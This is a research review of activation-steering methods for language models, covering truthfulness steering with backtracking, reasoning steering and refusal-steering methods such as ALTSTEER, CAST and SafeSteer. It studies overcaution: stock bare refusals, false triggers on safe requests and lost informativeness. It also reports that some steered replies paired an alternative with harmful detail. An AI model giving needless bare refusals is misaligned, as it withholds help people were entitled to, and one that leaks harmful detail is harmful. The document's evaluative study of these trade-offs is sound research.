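It is often hard to predict from a request alone that the model will state a falsehood. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore monitors the answer as the model writes it. After each token, classifiers on 24 attention heads estimate the probability that the answer is going wrong. If the average estimate exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and the model rewrites them with steering, which stays on for the rest of the answer. The strength of the steering is proportional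 to the estimated probability.

Backtracking is essential to this method. Without it, the product of the truth and informativeness scores fell from 80.6% to 62.1%, below the unmodified model's 66.5%. The classifiers usually detected a problem only after the model had written the false statement.

The next table shows how the maximum strength affected Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to *TruthfulQA*.

| Strength | True | Informative |
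|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 66.8% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 84.4% |
| 45 | 83.6% | 93.9% |
| 60 | 93.9% | 85.8% |
| 70 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 18.5% |

Informativeness fell as Cheng and colleagues steered more heads, and it fell steeply at high steering strengths. At a strength of 100, the truth score was nearly perfect, but four-fifths of the answers were uninformative. At 60, the strength they chose, abstention can't explain the gain in the truth score, because at least 93% of the informative answers were true, compared with at most 67% for the unmodified model.

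The loss of informativeness at that setting is harder to judge because the baseline without intervention may have used different settings. Informativeness was 15 points below that baseline even at a strength of 2, which should change very little. It was equally low when the threshold was so high that the method should rarely have acted. If the true baseline is nearer 84%, a strength of 60 caused no measured loss of informativeness.

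Intervening selectively did little to protect informativeness. With the threshold at zero, so that the software always intervened, 86.4% of answers were informative, compared with 85.8% at the chosen threshold. One reason may be that the trigger still went off on at least 407 of the 817 questions.

### How much of the push reaches sound reasoning

Selective methods are attractive partly because an ordinary steering vector also pushes answers that were already going well. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for mathematical reasoning, using a vector built from the difference between average activations on sound reasoning, which led to a right answer, and faulty reasoning, which led to a wrong one. When the strength of the push was proportional to how far the activations lay along this vector, sound reasoning was pushed 39.4% as strongly as faulty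 reasoning.

If 80% of a model's reasoning is sound, about 61% of the total push would go to reasoning that needed no correction (0.8 × 0.394 ≈ 0.32 units, compared with 0.2 units for faulty reasoning). This overlap alone doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such steering does more harm than good, because a push may leave sound reasoning unchanged.

DynaSteer gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each group. For example, if the group averages differ by (2, 2) and the variances within the groups are 4 and 1, the new direction is (0.5, 2). DynaSteer also intervenes mainly early in the reasoning, at points where the next-token prediction is uncertain. In the DynaSteer paper's analysis of faulty reasoning, repeated attempts from uncertain points recovered a correct answer 58.3% of the time, compared with at most 12.3% from points of low uncertainty.

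### What users get when the trigger is right

Even when an intervention triggers correctly, it can give the user less help than the model could safely have given. Kwon and colleagues searched replies to harmful requests for stock refusals, meaning fixed phrases such as "I can't answer that" with little or no explanation, and found that existing steering methods often produced them. SafeSteer, which steers towards safe content instead of refusal, still gave stock refusals in a substantial share of replies. The list of phrases came from Llama's refusals, so the search could miss phrases that other models use.

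ALTSTEER tries to make the model refuse and then offer something useful. It uses an "alternative" vector alongside the refusal vector. To build the alternative vector, Kwon and colleagues prompt the model to refuse the same requests in two ways, once with a reason and a safe suggestion and once with a bare refusal. They take the difference between the average activations under the two prompts, then remove the part that points along the refusal vector.

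The refusal vector weakens as the answer proceeds, while the alternative vector strengthens. At token i of a maximum of 512, the software multiplies the refusal vector's starting strength by 1 − √(i/512) and the alternative vector's by 1 + √(i/512). On Llama, the refusal vector's strength falls from 1.5 to 0.75 by token 128, while the alternative vector's rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

GPT-4o judged replies to 1,345 harmful requests. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of replies that offered an alternative but also contained harmful detail.

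| Model and method | Offers an alternative | Offers one safely | Offers one with harmful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama with CAST | 21.9% | 21.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama with SafeSteer | 32.0% | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama with ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 84.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen with CAST | 70.6% | 67.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen with SafeSteer | 90.2% | 85.0% | 5.2% |
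| Qwen with ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 83.1% | 7.2% |

ALTSTEER made Llama much more constructive, but more than one in eight of its replies combined an alternative with information that could help someone do harm. Qwen already offered alternatives, so ALTSTEER improved it little. CAST made Qwen less constructive, cutting the share of replies with a safe alternative by 17 percentage points. Measured only by refusals, this loss would look like an improvement.

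SafeSteer's results on Llama may be overstated. On one set of 100 requests, its scores are identical to ALTSTEER's, although it barely changed the model's behaviour on the other sets. The matching scores may be a copying error. If the true figure for that set was close to the unmodified model's, SafeSteer's average would be about 26% instead of 32%.

The judge counted any specific explanation or suggestion as an alternative, so a single sentence could be enough. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. The reply contains a refusal and an offer to explain how to report vulnerabilities responsibly, but not the explanation itself.

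Prompting can achieve similar results. Kwon and colleagues also tried detecting bare refusals and asking the model to rewrite them with a safe guideline. On Llama, this produced replies with both a refusal and an alternative at least as often as ALTSTEER on all four sets of requests, but it needed an average of 1.6 model calls per request instead of one.

Offering an alternative could also reduce the harm of a false trigger, since an explanation and a suggestion are more useful than a bare refusal. That would lower L without changing f. *XSTest* wouldn't measure this benefit, because it counts a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal.

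### Testing for lost content

None of these studies counted the relevant facts in an answer. They measured utility mostly through compliance labels, yes-or-no judgements of informativeness, and short or final answers. The AlpacaEval win rates and MM-Vet's graded answers come closest to measuring content, but neither shows which facts are missing.

Coverage would take unusually little work to measure for methods with an on-off trigger, such as CAST and ALTSTEER. With greedy decoding, a request that doesn't set off the trigger gets the same answer as it would without the intervention, so researchers need to compare only the answers that changed. If they ran 10,000 varied safe requests and 2% set off the trigger, they would need to check only 200 pairs of answers against reference facts. They could then report the false-trigger rate for each topic and the average loss of coverage per trigger.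 AlphaSteer and MoRAS can alter every answer slightly, so testing them would require a random sample of all requests.
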